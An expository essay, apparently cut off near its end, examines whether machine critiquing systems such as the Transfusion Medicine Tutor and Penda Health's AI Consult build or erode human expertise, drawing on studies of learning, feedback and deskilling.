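# Whether machine critiquing builds or erodes human expertise

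## What a machine critic is and how its effect on skill is measured

A critiquing system, or critic, is software that reviews a solution a person has already proposed, such as a diagnosis, a treatment plan, an engineering design or a draft of a text, and comments on its errors or omissions. The spelling checker is the most familiar example, though a very narrow one. Researchers in medicine and engineering began to build more ambitious critics in the 1980s, and Hägglund (1993), in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, credits a 1986 book by Perry Miller on medical applications with bringing the idea to a wider audience. Someone who works with a critic for years receives a great deal of correction, but it is not obvious whether this improves the person's own skill or only the work they produce with the critic's help.

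Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs clinics in Nairobi, currently uses a critic called AI Consult, which is based on a large language model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that the clinician sees the patient and fills in the electronic record as usual. The model checks the entries in the background at set points, such as after the clinician enters the vital signs and main complaint, and again after the history and physical examination. A green light means the clinician can continue, a yellow light offers advice, and a red light requires the clinician to review the comment before continuing. The clinician makes the final decision. An earlier version gave feedback only on request, but clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits, so Penda made the checking automatic.

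A machine critic differs from older advisory software in its input. *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a Canadian defence research report, contrasts it with the expert system, which takes a description of a problem and produces an answer. A critic takes the description together with the person's own partial or complete solution, and comments on that solution. Critics can be differential or analytical. A differential critic, such as the anaesthesia program ATTENDING, works out its own answer and reports where the person's answer differs. An analytical critic checks the person's solution against rules without producing its own. JANUS, a kitchen design program, checked for undesirable spatial relationships between kitchen units, but was not guaranteed to find every fault. The type of critic probably matters for skill, because a differential critic can pull people's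 work towards the machine's solution, which Irandoust warns may hamper creativity or promote overconfidence. An analytical critic can point to a fault and leave the repair to the person.

Two other arrangements serve as comparisons. A machine-first aid gives its answer before the person has formed one. With a classic expert system, for example, a doctor enters the findings, receives a diagnosis, and must accept or reject a conclusion they had no part in reaching. A concurrent aid marks findings while the person is still working. One example is Overjet's PARL Assist, which helps dentists detect periapical radiolucencies, dark areas around the root tips of teeth on an X-ray. The US clearance text reproduced by Innolitics describes it as "concurrent read" software.

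With a critic, the person forms the first judgement, whereas a machine-first aid forms it for them. With a concurrent aid, it is unclear which judgement comes first. The dentist sees the software's marks while reading the image, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the dentist would have found the spot alone. Real products can also combine these types. A comment that reaches a clinician after the history but before the diagnosis may well suggest the diagnosis. The software is then a critic of the history and a machine-first aid for what follows.

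### Two expectations about skill

Gerhard Fischer and colleagues, who built critics for programmers and designers from the late 1980s, expected people to learn from the critics during ordinary work. Sumner, Bonnardel and Kallak (1997), in *The Cognitive Ergonomics of Knowledge-Based Design Support Systems*, explain why, starting from Donald Schön's account of how professionals think. Designers work until something fails to meet their expectations (a "breakdown"), reflect on how to get past it, and apply what they learned to the next attempt. A critic adds breakdowns that the designer would otherwise have missed, and each one concerns a problem the designer is working on at that moment. The designer learns as a by-product of doing the task, which psychologists call incidental learning.

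Researchers who worked on critics differed on how much learning matters. According to Irandoust, Barry Silverman held that a critic's job is to remind experts of skills they have neglected to apply. Experts may learn from this, but learning is not an objective. Silverman left teaching to tutors, which are programs for narrow domains where the builders can list every error a student might make. The two kinds of program can overlap, since the Transfusion Medicine Tutor, a teaching program for blood-bank work, grew out of a critic.

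Sumner and colleagues also looked for evidence of learning. They watched four professional designers of telephone menus each work for 90 minutes with a critic that checked menus against interface guidelines and an existing product. All four sometimes predicted a comment before the critic displayed it. The two highly experienced designers anticipated some comments that the critic had not yet shown them, presumably because they already knew the rules. The two less experienced designers anticipated only comments they had already seen in that session, which Sumner and colleagues took as some indication that they had learned the rules on the job.

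That reading is reasonable, but the evidence is thin. The least experienced designer received 15 comments and anticipated only one, and the designers were not tested afterwards with the critic switched off. It is also unclear what they had learned. The less experienced pair showed that they knew the rules existed, but not that they knew what to do about them. They seemed to adopt strategies for avoiding comments, choosing consistency with the older product over the usability guidelines after only brief thought. By contrast, one of the experienced designers anticipated a comment about a fifth option on a menu that should have had four, and decided to go back to the marketing unit and argue for dropping a feature.

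*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives grounds for expecting the opposite. It discusses industrial plants where operators watch automatic controls and take over when the controls fail. Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, so a once-expert operator who has spent years monitoring may take over as a novice and set the process oscillating. Mental skills also depend on practice. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they retrieve it often, and the knowledge needed to devise a new strategy develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked. Yet operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal. Bainbridge added that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

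She extended the point to computers that only give advice. A person following advice reacts more slowly than one who has worked out the sequence of actions, and gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'". She also wondered whether operators would learn little from a display that presented information so well that they never had to think to take it in.

Bainbridge was writing mainly about machines that do the work or tell people how to do it, so her argument may apply less to critics. A critic leaves the proposing to the person and then gives feedback. Bainbridge held that knowledge depends on use and feedback, so by her reasoning the skill of proposing ought to survive. Checking is more obviously at risk. A clinician who can count on a red light over any serious omission has less reason to reread the notes, and people presumably keep up the habit of rereading by practising it. If so, a critic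 could make the same person better at proposing but worse at checking, and a test that asks people only to solve fresh problems might not detect a decline in how well they catch their own mistakes.

### Why good aided performance proves nothing about learning

Scores obtained while the critic is running cannot decide between Fischer and Bainbridge, because they measure the person and the machine together. If a clinician forgets a test but adds it after reading the critic's comment, the submitted plan is the same as that of a clinician who never forgot. The two clinicians' aided performance (how well they do while the machine is available) is identical, but their unaided performance (how well they do alone on new cases) may be very different.

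Even if one could subtract the machine's share, a person's performance during practice might not show how much they had learned. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as the temporary fluctuations in behaviour or knowledge that can be observed during or just after practice, and learning as the relatively permanent changes that support later use. Each can occur without the other. In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. Rats that received no food at the goal made many errors and seemed to wander. When one such group began to find food there on day 11, its errors promptly fell to about the level of rats that had received food all along. The rats had been learning the maze for the first ten days, but their performance had not shown it.

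The reverse case matters more for aids. Pan and Bjork (2020) point out in *Acquiring an Accurate Mental Model of Human Learning* that someone who repeats one type of mathematics problem improves quickly, but often does far less well when the skill is needed later in other circumstances. They explain this with a theory that separates how easily a person can retrieve something now from how well the person has stored it. In this theory, study and retrieval add less to storage when the material is already easy to retrieve, so performance in practice may even correlate negatively with what the person retains. The theory is about memory in general and makes no specific prediction about software, but it gives a reason to distrust practice that a machine has made easy.

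Pan and Bjork also give two tests that learning must pass: retention and transfer. Retention means keeping knowledge or skill for weeks, months or years. Transfer means being able to apply it in situations that differ from those of training. A clinician who remembers last month's comment about one patient's dosage shows retention. Avoiding the same kind of error with a different drug shows transfer as well.

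Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) write in *When AI performs, what remains?*, a review of research on generative AI, "Assisted performance is not retained competence." The review also cites customer-support agents who kept part of their productivity gain during outages of their AI assistant, so gains made with an aid do not always disappear without it. Measuring performance only with the aid doesn't show whether people would keep any of the gain.

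People who perform worse without the machine may have lost a skill or never acquired it. Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person once had, which *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes as atrophy through sustained disuse. Missed learning is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it. Riva and colleagues report the name "never-skilling" for much the same thing. A claim of deskilling needs a measurement from before the machine was in use, as in the colonoscopy study in which experienced doctors found fewer growths unaided after AI had come into routine use. Missed learning is much easier to overlook because trainees who never had the skill show no decline, so it can be detected only by comparing them with trainees who learned in some other way.

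### Two quantities and a worked example

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a way to separate these matters. The framework is for people who judge whether online claims are true, but it applies to critics with little change. People would be randomly assigned to different kinds of practice and later tested on new cases without the AI. One group would see the AI's verdict before judging. Another would see evidence and have to judge before seeing the verdict, which is close to working with a critic, except that the verdict does not depend on the person's judgement. A third group would practise without AI, and a fourth would do something unrelated.

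The first quantity, the Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE), is the later unaided difference between two practice conditions. In simplified notation:

$$\text{ETE}(c,k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y^{\text{delay}}(c) - Y^{\text{delay}}(k)\,\right]$$

Here $Y^{\text{delay}}(c)$ is the score a person would get working alone after the delay, having practised under condition $c$; $Y^{\text{delay}}(k)$ is the score the same person would get had they practised under the comparison condition $k$ instead; and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over people and cases. The delay, the type of case and the other resources allowed must be the same for both conditions.

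The second quantity, the Tool-Removal Cost (TRC), is the immediate effect of having the tool available. After practice, the experimenter switches the tool on or off at random for new cases and compares the scores. The name is unfortunate, as Trattner more or less concedes, because TRC measures neither lost skill nor dependence. A good tool can produce a large TRC even among people who have learned a great deal.

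In a hypothetical example, three groups practise the same task for some weeks and then take a test alone a month later.

| Group (all figures invented) | Score during practice | Score alone, one month later |
|---|---|---|
| Practised with a critic | 90% (aided) | 70% |
| Practised with a machine-first aid | 92% (aided) | 60% |
| Practised alone | 65% (unaided) | 68% |

During practice, the machine-first group leads, the critic group is just behind, and the people working alone trail by 25 points or more. A month later, the critic group leads and the machine-first group is last. Someone choosing between the two aids by practice scores would therefore have picked the wrong one for building skill. Compared with practising alone, the ETE is +2 points for the critic and −8 points for the machine-first aid, a difference of 10 points.

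The 20-point difference between the critic group's scores in the table, 90% and 70%, includes forgetting as well as the TRC, because the scores were taken a month apart. Suppose that on the last day of practice a random half of the group had worked on new cases with the critic switched off and scored 72%, while the other half scored 90% with it on. If the cases were equally hard, the TRC would be 18 points and the other 2 points would be forgetting.

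Trattner's own illustration had this sort of problem. In a study of 552 US adults judging health claims, those who saw the AI's verdict first scored 88.6% with the AI and 69.2% without it. However, the aided trials always came before the unaided ones, so practice or fatigue may account for some of the gap. About eight days later, 474 of the participants judged new claims without the AI's answers. The results did not show an advantage for those who had committed to a judgement before seeing the AI's verdict, but they did not establish that the two interfaces were equivalent either.

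The table does not show whether the machine-first group's 8-point deficit reflects a loss of skill, because it omits the groups' starting scores. If all three groups averaged 55% on a comparable test beforehand, the machine-first group improved by 5 points and the group practising alone by 13. In that case every group improved, but the machine-first group missed some learning. If they all began at 66%, the machine-first group's final score of 60% is a fall of 6 points, and deskilling becomes a fair description. Even then, a comparison with people who did no practice would be needed. If they also fell from 66% to 60%, the aid failed to prevent ordinary forgetting but did no more harm than not practising.

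The critic's 2-point lead over practising alone is the least trustworthy figure in the example, because in a real study a gap that small could easily be chance. Trattner insists that a difference too uncertain to count as a gain doesn't show equality either; researchers have to decide in advance how small a gap they will treat as none. Unaided practice is also a demanding standard to beat. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that AI that guides people with questions or withholds the answer can prevent later losses, but that earlier work had not shown it to leave people better off than having no AI. Other forms of help have sometimes beaten unaided practice. Riva and colleagues cite an experiment in which ordinary generative AI, with no special teaching design, raised undergraduates' scores when they worked without it by 0.27 standard deviations, and the benefit was still there after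 a week.

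## How a blood-bank critic was turned into a tutor

In the 1990s a group at Ohio State University ran one of the few experiments in which people practised with a critic and then took a test without it. The program was the Transfusion Medicine Tutor (TMT). It taught medical technology students, who train to run hospital laboratory tests, to identify antibodies in a patient's blood. TMT was closely related to the Antibody Identification Assistant (AIDA), a critic for qualified technologists. Crowley and Medvedeva (2005) note that developers have long built knowledge-based systems to support medical decisions but have rarely designed them to teach health professionals. The tutored students did far better on the test than the comparison group, but their tutoring had included more than critiques.

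### The task

Red blood cells have sugars or proteins on their surface called antigens, which differ from person to person. A transfusion or a pregnancy can expose someone to an antigen their own cells lack, and they may form an antibody against it. Manduzio (2024), in *Alloantibody Identification*, puts the rate at 2% to 6% in recent studies. If the patient later receives blood that carries the antigen, the antibody can destroy the transfused cells. The laboratory must therefore identify a patient's antibodies before choosing safe blood.

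Technologists do this indirectly, by mixing the patient's plasma with sample red cells whose antigens are known and grading the clumping from 0 (no reaction) to 4+ (strong). Manduzio describes a first screen with three sample cells, followed by a panel of 11 if the screen is positive. If a cell carrying an antigen does not react, the patient probably lacks the antibody against that antigen, so the technologist can rule that antibody out. The technologist then looks for an antibody or combination of antibodies that explains the reactions.

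Crossing off can go wrong because of an effect called dosage. People inherit two copies of each blood group gene, and some antigens come in pairs, such as M and N. A donor with two copies of the M version has homozygous cells, which carry a lot of M. A donor with one copy of each version has heterozygous cells, which carry both antigens but less M. A weak antibody to M may clump the homozygous cells but not the heterozygous ones. A guideline from AABB, an association for transfusion medicine, lists dosage as one reason an antibody may react with only some of the cells that carry its antigen.

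One of Manduzio's cases shows how misleading this can be. The patient had anti-M, an antibody against the M antigen, and the panel of 11 cells gave these results:

| Cells | Carry M? | Carry N? | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 7, 8 | Yes | No | 2+ |
| 11 | Yes | No | 1+ |
| 2, 4, 5, 6 | Yes | Yes | None |
| 3, 9, 10 | No | Yes | None |

Half of the eight cells that carry M did not react. A technologist who ruled out anti-M because cell 2, 4, 5 or 6 did not react would have excluded the correct antibody. To prevent this error, Manduzio's protocol requires at least two non-reacting homozygous cells before a technologist rules out most of the common antibodies. Under its "rule of three", a technologist should also have three reacting cells with the antigen and three non-reacting cells without it before naming an antibody.

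Patients with two antibodies are even harder. The combined reactions can look like those of a third antibody that the patient does not have. One antibody can also mask another if every cell that would react with the second already reacts with the first. The technologist then has to choose extra cells that distinguish the two.

### One critique, step by step

*The use of computers in teaching clinical laboratory science* (Miller, Smith and colleagues, 1993) describes an early version of TMT with 30 real patient cases. The student chooses tests from a menu and sees the results. While reading a panel, the student can use colour-coded buttons to mark each antibody as ruled out, unlikely, possible, likely or confirmed. These marks replace the notes a technologist would make on paper. They also let the program check the student's reasoning long before the student gives a final answer.

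Suppose a student finds a cell that did not react, sees that it carries the s antigen, and marks anti-s as ruled out. The s antigen is paired with S, much as M is with N, and this cell carries both. The program compares the mark with a model of how experts solve cases and detects that the student has relied on a heterozygous cell. It immediately displays a message warning that ruling out anti-s on this cell is risky, because a cell with both s and S may react more weakly than one with s alone, or not at all, even when the patient has anti-s.

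The message does not reveal whether the patient has anti-s. The student may be right that the antibody is absent, because the critique addresses only the evidence for that conclusion. To settle this, the student still has to find a homozygous cell and check whether it reacted. The program leaves that work to the student, as an analytical critic would, even though it has the answer to the case.

By the time of the experiment, the program watched for four kinds of error:

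- **Commission:** the student draws a conclusion that the evidence does not support, as with anti-s.
- **Omission:** the student fails to draw a conclusion that the evidence does support, such as ruling out an antibody when a suitable cell has not reacted.
- **Incomplete protocol:** the student gives an answer without enough independent evidence. Examples are ignoring the rule of three and failing to test whether the patient's own cells carry the antigen. This second check, called antigen typing, is useful because people do not normally make antibodies against antigens that they have.
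- **Inconsistency with the data:** the final answer leaves some reactions unexplained.

The early version also checked whether a final answer was plausible, based on how likely the test results would be if the answer were correct and how often the answer occurs in the population. Anti-C on its own, for example, is relatively rare in a patient whose blood is Rh-negative. One expert called implausible answers "unicorns" and advised students who arrived at one to go back and check. Miller and colleagues included cases that had led practising technologists to such answers.

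More advanced students could also ask for the program's own interpretation of a panel. The instructions told them to interpret the data first, and the program then placed arrows only under the antibodies they had not marked appropriately. Miller and colleagues designed it this way so that students would form their own conclusions and not have to read material they already knew. But students could still ask before they had interpreted the data. One student in a trial class liked the program because "if you don't have a clue, it gives you a clue." Someone who regularly uses a critic this way is getting something closer to a machine-first aid.

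### From AIDA to the tutor, and back

TMT, the tutor, and AIDA, the critic, are probably best seen as branches of one project, although TMT is usually described as an offshoot of AIDA. While developing the critic, the group found that many students and laboratory staff had serious difficulty with weak or multiple antibodies, so they modified it for teaching. The dates suggest that the tutor also influenced the critic. *The transfusion medicine tutor* (Smith, Miller and colleagues, 1992) described the tutor three years before *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) reported how technologists performed with the critic. A grant summary published by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) also describes a planned tool kit for working technologists as an enhancement of the tutor, which was already functioning.

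The planned tool kit was meant to reduce errors in the laboratory and to train technologists while they worked. The training aim is very close to what Fischer and his colleagues expected of critics for designers, but the published results for AIDA concern error reduction. Guerlain and colleagues gave four difficult cases to two groups of technologists, one working with the critic and one with no computer support. The critic group made significantly fewer misdiagnoses, with reductions of 30% to 62% depending on the case.

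The critic group also tended to do better on a case that AIDA's knowledge did not fully cover. Guerlain and colleagues thought this was because the technologists were doing the task themselves, which gave them a basis for judging the computer's reasoning. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reports a pilot study with 32 technologists that is consistent with this. A version that completed subtasks on request led to 29% more errors than the critiquing version.

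All of this evidence is about how people performed while using the critic. The reductions of 30% to 62% show that it helped, but not that anyone would have made fewer errors without it the following week.

The group first gave the students something close to the critic alone. The original TMT consisted only of complete cases, which the students solved while the program responded to their mistakes. The results of an early trial were disappointing, and many students seemed overwhelmed by the amount of material, even though they had already covered it in their courses.

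The group had concluded that a program that only reacts to errors may not be the most efficient or effective way to teach, at least for students with so many difficulties. They therefore added five lessons and a paper checklist. The first four lessons taught the separate parts of the task, and the fifth combined them in complete cases. The checklist set out the steps of a good solution and the goals behind the program's critiques.

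This early failure deserves more attention because the version that disappointed is the one most like a workplace critic. Such a critic comments on whatever a person gets wrong, without arranging cases from easy to hard or teaching the parts of a task before the whole. Experienced technologists may cope well with this, since they make fewer errors and can fit each comment into what they already know. A trainee who joins a laboratory that uses a critic is more like the overwhelmed students. The group published no scores for the early version, though, so it is unclear how badly it did.

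### The first study

In *The Transfusion Medicine Tutor*, Obradovich (1996) reports two studies of the revised program. The first involved 30 third-year university students who had finished their lectures and laboratory classes on blood groups but had not yet started clinical placements. They were paid volunteers at a university whose staff had not helped to develop TMT. The researchers randomly assigned 15 students to be tutored and 15 to a control group.

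Every student first learned to use the screens and then solved a pretest case with the critiquing switched off. It was designed so that the reactions of two antibodies looked like those of a third. All the students then went through the five lessons, with the same practice cases and quizzes. Finally, they solved two new cases, again without critiques. The first matched the pretest case, and the researchers randomized which of the two came before the lessons, so a difference in difficulty between them is unlikely to explain the results. In the second new case, one antibody masked another.

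The control group got no comments from the program until the end of each exercise, when a summary showed them where their answer differed from the correct one and how an expert would have proceeded. The tutored group saw the same summaries and received immediate critiques as well. The researchers told this group to make a mistake on purpose in the first lesson so that they would see a critique and notice that it gave a reason. They also had the checklist and could ask a human instructor questions.

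| Students with the wrong answer | Pretest case | First final case (matched) | Second final case (masking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutored group (15 students) | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Control group (15 students) | 14 | 11 | 11 |

A gap this size is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the two kinds of practice had been equally effective, a result this favourable to tutoring would have occurred about 13 times in 10,000 on the first final case and about twice in 10,000 on the second. The control group's improvement, from 14 wrong answers to 11, was too small to distinguish from chance.

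The tutored students might have solved the first final case by remembering that a pattern which looks like one antibody can come from two others. The second case, which involved masking, was a different problem, and 14 of the 15 tutored students solved it. That is some evidence of transfer, though to a case of the same general type and within the same program. The lessons presumably prepared students for masking too, since the group regarded it as one of the main difficulties of the task.

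The researchers also used the computer's logs to count how many students made each kind of error at least once on the pretest and on the matched final case:

| Error made at least once (15 students per group) | Tutored, pretest | Control, pretest | Tutored, final case | Control, final case | Published p-value, final case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruled out a correct antibody by an invalid rule-out | 7 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
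| Failed to rule out an antibody when appropriate | 13 | 13 | 5 | 11 | 0.03 |
| Did no antigen typing | 9 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.007 |
| Did not satisfy the rule of three | 7 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.04 |
| Left negative reactions unexplained | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Left positive reactions unexplained | 14 | 11 | 2 | 8 | 0.03 |

Tutoring significantly reduced four of the six errors under one-sided tests, which count only differences in the tutored group's favour. A two-sided test, which also allows for tutoring having made things worse, doubles the p-values here because the groups are the same size. Three of the four then rise just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and only antigen typing remains clearly below it. The doubled p-values for final answers stay far below it, at about 0.0025 and 0.0005. The study is therefore strong evidence that the tutored students solved more cases, but much weaker evidence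 about which habits had changed.

The top row corresponds to the anti-s critique. The number of tutored students who ruled out a correct antibody fell from 7 to 2, while the control group went from 5 to 4. The trend is in the right direction, but a difference of 2 against 4 proves very little. The row also leaves out students whose invalid rule-out did no harm because the patient didn't have that antibody. The critiques may well have taught students to distrust heterozygous cells, but these figures do not establish it.

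Some of the other errors depend partly on convention. According to NIH's summary of the tool-kit project, the group found little agreement among laboratories on procedures for identifying antibodies, and some laboratories had no standard protocol. A student who skips the rule of three breaks the protocol built into TMT but might not break another hospital's protocol. The final answers do not depend on convention in this way, because each case had a correct solution.

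### What else the tutored group received

The control group also received a form of critique, since its students read an expert's solution after every exercise. The study therefore compares two kinds of critique, with the control group's coming later and covering larger pieces of work. The control group's poor results show that a summary at the end taught these students little, even when it pointed out the difference between their answer and the right one.

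Miller and colleagues had predicted this. They argued that help has much more impact while the student is still focused on a particular set of data than in a summary at the end of the case. A student who learns at the end that the patient had two antibodies, after ruling out a dozen others, has to work out which of those steps went wrong. If a message appears right after an invalid rule-out, the student doesn't have to search for the mistake.

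But the experiment doesn't show whether timing made the difference, because the tutored group also had an instructor and a checklist. The instructor could have explained heterozygous cells to a puzzled student as well as the program did. The researchers designed the treatment as a "best-case" environment for teaching and acknowledged that they could not separate the contributions of the computer, the teacher and the checklist. Separating them fully would have required eight groups, one for each combination of the three. With 30 students, that would have left an average of fewer than four per group.

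One aim of the grant that paid for the evaluation was to find out how much additional learning results from the program's intelligent tutoring functions (NIH, 1995). The first study gives an upper estimate at best. The tutored group was ahead by 60 and 67 percentage points on the two final cases, and some unknown part of that lead is due to the critiques.

The checklist is a further problem. The machine's critiques were turned off for the final cases, but the tutored students could still use their checklist, and the control group had never received one. A fair comparison of unaided performance has to allow both groups the same resources.

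The checklist may matter most for the result that looks firmest. Before the lessons, 9 of the 15 tutored students did no antigen typing. Afterwards only one omitted it, while the number in the control group stayed at 8. A step-by-step list that includes a test, as this one presumably did, keeps people from forgetting it. The students may have absorbed the habit from dozens of critiques, or they may have read the step off the checklist beside them. The checklist is less likely to explain everything. Finding two antibodies behind a pattern that suggests a third takes reasoning about particular cells, which a general list of steps cannot do for the student.

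The result still matters to teachers. If lessons, critiques, a checklist and an instructor together take students from no correct answers to nearly all correct, the combination is worth having, and a laboratory could give every new technologist a checklist to keep. The weaknesses matter when the result is used as evidence that critiquing builds skill by itself.

### The second study

Smith and colleagues (1998) report in *Successful Use of an Expert System to Teach Diagnostic Reasoning* that teachers asked for a version of TMT that students could use without an instructor. The researchers therefore ran a second study in which 36 students used the program with all the tutoring functions on and no instructor. Obradovich reports that 19% solved the pretest case and 83% to 86% solved the final cases.

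The students improved a great deal with no teacher in the room, so the instructor cannot have been essential to gains of this kind. However, the study compared the students only with their own performance before the lessons, and the published summaries mention no control group. Some of the improvement could still have come from practice alone, or from getting used to the program's screens.

The control group from the first study gives a rough idea of how much practice and summaries contributed. Those students practised on the same program with summaries only, and the share with a correct answer rose from 7% to 27%. If the lessons and cases in the second study were similar, practice and summaries would account for perhaps 20 points of its gain of about 65, and the rest would have come from the critiques and whatever teaching material accompanied them. The comparison is loose because students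 were not randomly assigned between the two studies, and because the second group started from a better position, with about one in five correct on the pretest, against one in 30 across both groups of the first study. Still, it is the best available reason to think that a good part of the gain came from the critiques themselves.

Obradovich also analysed computer logs and videos from both studies to understand the roles of the computer and the teacher. Such records can show who helped a student at a given moment, but not whether the student would have solved the final case without that help. Testing that would require comparing groups that differed only in the help they received.

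The published figures for these studies vary slightly, but not enough to affect the conclusions. For the tutored group in the first study, Obradovich gives 80% to 93% correct on the final cases, while Obradovich and colleagues (1996), in another conference paper about the tutor, give 87% to 93%. With 15 students, 80% is 12 correct answers and 87% is 13, so the figures differ by one student. Smith, Obradovich and colleagues (1998), in *Design concepts underlying the use of an expert system*, report improvements of 87–93% with tutoring and 20% in the control group. These are percentage-point changes from the pretest, and the control group's 20% is the rise from 7% to 27%. The gain of 64–66% that Smith and colleagues report for the second study likewise matches the rise from 19% to 83–86%, apart from rounding.

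### How long the skill lasted

In the first study, the students worked through the final cases after the fifth lesson, and the researchers did not bring them back later. The accounts of the second study do not mention a delayed test either. The studies offer modest evidence of transfer, but they do not show whether the students could still identify two antibodies behind a misleading pattern a month later.

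The gap is unfortunate because there are reasons to expect some forgetting. The students had practised one type of problem intensively, with help at every step, and then took the test while the method was fresh. Pan and Bjork warn that performance under those conditions can overstate learning. The students had also already forgotten, or never properly grasped, what their courses taught them about the same task. But they were about to start clinical placements, where they might have practised further and kept the skill.

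The students' opinions are no substitute for a later test. After the final cases, 14 of the 15 tutored students agreed or strongly agreed that they had learned a great deal from the program. So did 13 of the 15 control students, of whom 11 had just got each final case wrong. Nine control students agreed strongly, compared with six tutored students. All 30 said they would recommend the program. Obradovich and colleagues sensibly concluded that researchers should judge such systems by objective performance, not by questionnaires.

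The group later mailed TMT to seven sites for wider testing and asked instructors and students there to fill in questionnaires in exchange for a free copy.

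## What a critique must contain for a person to learn from it

The blood-bank students received critiques together with lessons, a checklist and an instructor, so their results cannot show which part of a critique people learn from. Researchers have studied the parts separately in computer-based feedback. A comment on someone's work can flag an error, give the correct answer, or explain why the attempt fails and the answer is better, and many comments do more than one of these.

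Suppose a doctor prescribes ibuprofen to a patient with kidney disease. A critic that displays only "Check this prescription" flags a problem but leaves the doctor to find the fault, understand it and choose another drug. If the critic gives the answer, "Prescribe paracetamol", the doctor can correct the prescription immediately but still has to infer what was wrong. If it gives the reason, that ibuprofen can reduce blood flow to the kidneys, the doctor must still choose a replacement but has learned something that also applies to naproxen, a related drug, and to the next patient with kidney disease.

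How much a flag reveals depends on the task. If a question has only two possible answers, "wrong" reveals the right one, but a flag on an essay leaves nearly all the work to the writer.

A critique that only marks answers right or wrong teaches very little. *Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students' learning outcomes* (2015) combines 70 results from 40 studies. Telling students only whether they were right had an average effect of 0.05 standard deviations on their learning. Giving the correct answer had an effect of 0.32, and elaborated feedback, such as an explanation, had an effect of 0.49. Mertens, Finn and Lindner found much the same ranking across 77 experiments in *Effects of computer-based feedback on lower- and higher-order learning outcomes* (2022). Elaborated feedback was most likely the best kind for both recall and transfer, and right-or-wrong feedback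 was less effective than the others.

Researchers disagree more about whether adding a reason to the answer helps. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues, 2023) also reports that a bare verdict does little, but says most studies found that an explanation added no benefit beyond that of the correct answer. The choice of test may explain much of the disagreement. *Explanation feedback is better than correct answer feedback for promoting transfer* (Butler, Godbole and Marsh, 2012) points out that most earlier studies repeated the original questions in the final test. In its two experiments, people read passages, answered questions about them and received the correct answer, an explanation or nothing. Two days later, answers and explanations had worked equally well for repeated questions, but explanations produced better results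 on new questions that required people to apply what they had learned. A doctor rarely sees the same case twice, so the result on new questions matters more for critics.

### What the person does with the comment

People generally remember an answer better if they produced it than if they read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. Trying to recall something also improves memory more than studying it again. Fraundorf and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which this advantage was 0.69 standard deviations when the final test came more than a day later, and 0.41 when it came sooner. People who try, get the answer wrong and then see the correct one also learn more than people who only read the correct answer. Anyone who works with a machine critic makes an attempt before it comments, so these findings are a good reason to expect critics to teach.

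*Generation and the subjective feeling of "aha!" are independently related to learning* cites a large meta-analysis in which the generation effect did not depend on the difficulty of the task, so harder work may not always mean more learning. The kind of thinking may matter more than the amount. *Performance Expectancies Moderate the Effectiveness of More or Less Generative Activities* explains that people who generate an answer have to go beyond the information in front of them, for example by linking it to what they already know.

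A critique that only flags an error may be enough for an expert who knows the rule and overlooked it, which is the user Silverman had in mind, but a trainee will often need the reason. According to *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials*, the benefit of added difficulty may depend on how much of a learner's limited working memory the material takes up. The same material takes up more of a novice's working memory than an expert's. *The Impact of Computer-Based Feedback Strategies on Students' Learning*, a meta-analysis of 46 studies, is consistent with this. It found that hints and cues had no significant effect, and that learners with little prior knowledge benefited significantly only from explanations. The best approach overall seemed to be to let learners keep trying until they were right and to give them explanations as well.

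### The meal experiments

This evidence suggests that people should learn from a critique that gives an answer and a reason after they have made an attempt. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested a very similar arrangement and found no sign that people learned from it.

Volunteers and paid crowdworkers took part in three online experiments. For each question, they chose which of two meals had more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Participants answered three questions on each of eight facts, in mixed order. The first question on a fact tested what the participant already knew, the second came with some form of help or feedback, and the third tested what the participant had learned.

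Each participant went through three conditions, with different facts in each. Two involved no AI and were the same in every experiment. In one, participants learned only whether their answer was right. In the other, they also read a short explanation. The third condition, which changed between experiments, used a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant. Its recommendations were always correct, but the instructions described it as "right most of the time but not always". Participants did not find out whether their answers to the questions it helped with were right.

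The researchers measured learning as normalized change, which is the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved. For someone who improved, the formula is:

$$c = \frac{\text{post} - \text{pre}}{1 - \text{pre}}$$

"Pre" and "post" are the shares of correct answers on the first and third questions. Going from 50% to 75% correct gives a score of 0.5, because the person closed half the gap to a perfect score. For someone who got worse, the researchers divided the fall by the starting score instead. The eight facts were spread over three conditions, so each person's score in each condition rested on only two or three facts, and only the averages mean much.

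| Experiment | Right or wrong only | Right or wrong plus explanation | Condition with the Meal Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (251 people) | 0.189 | 0.325 | Recommendation and explanation before choosing: 0.206 |
| 2 (268 people) | 0.157 | 0.354 | Own choice first, then recommendation and explanation: 0.121 |
| 3 (221 people) | 0.138 | 0.320 | Explanation without recommendation, before choosing: 0.342 |

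In Experiment 1, an ordinary machine-first aid helped people choose better at the time, but they learned no more from it than from being told only "Correct" or "Not quite".

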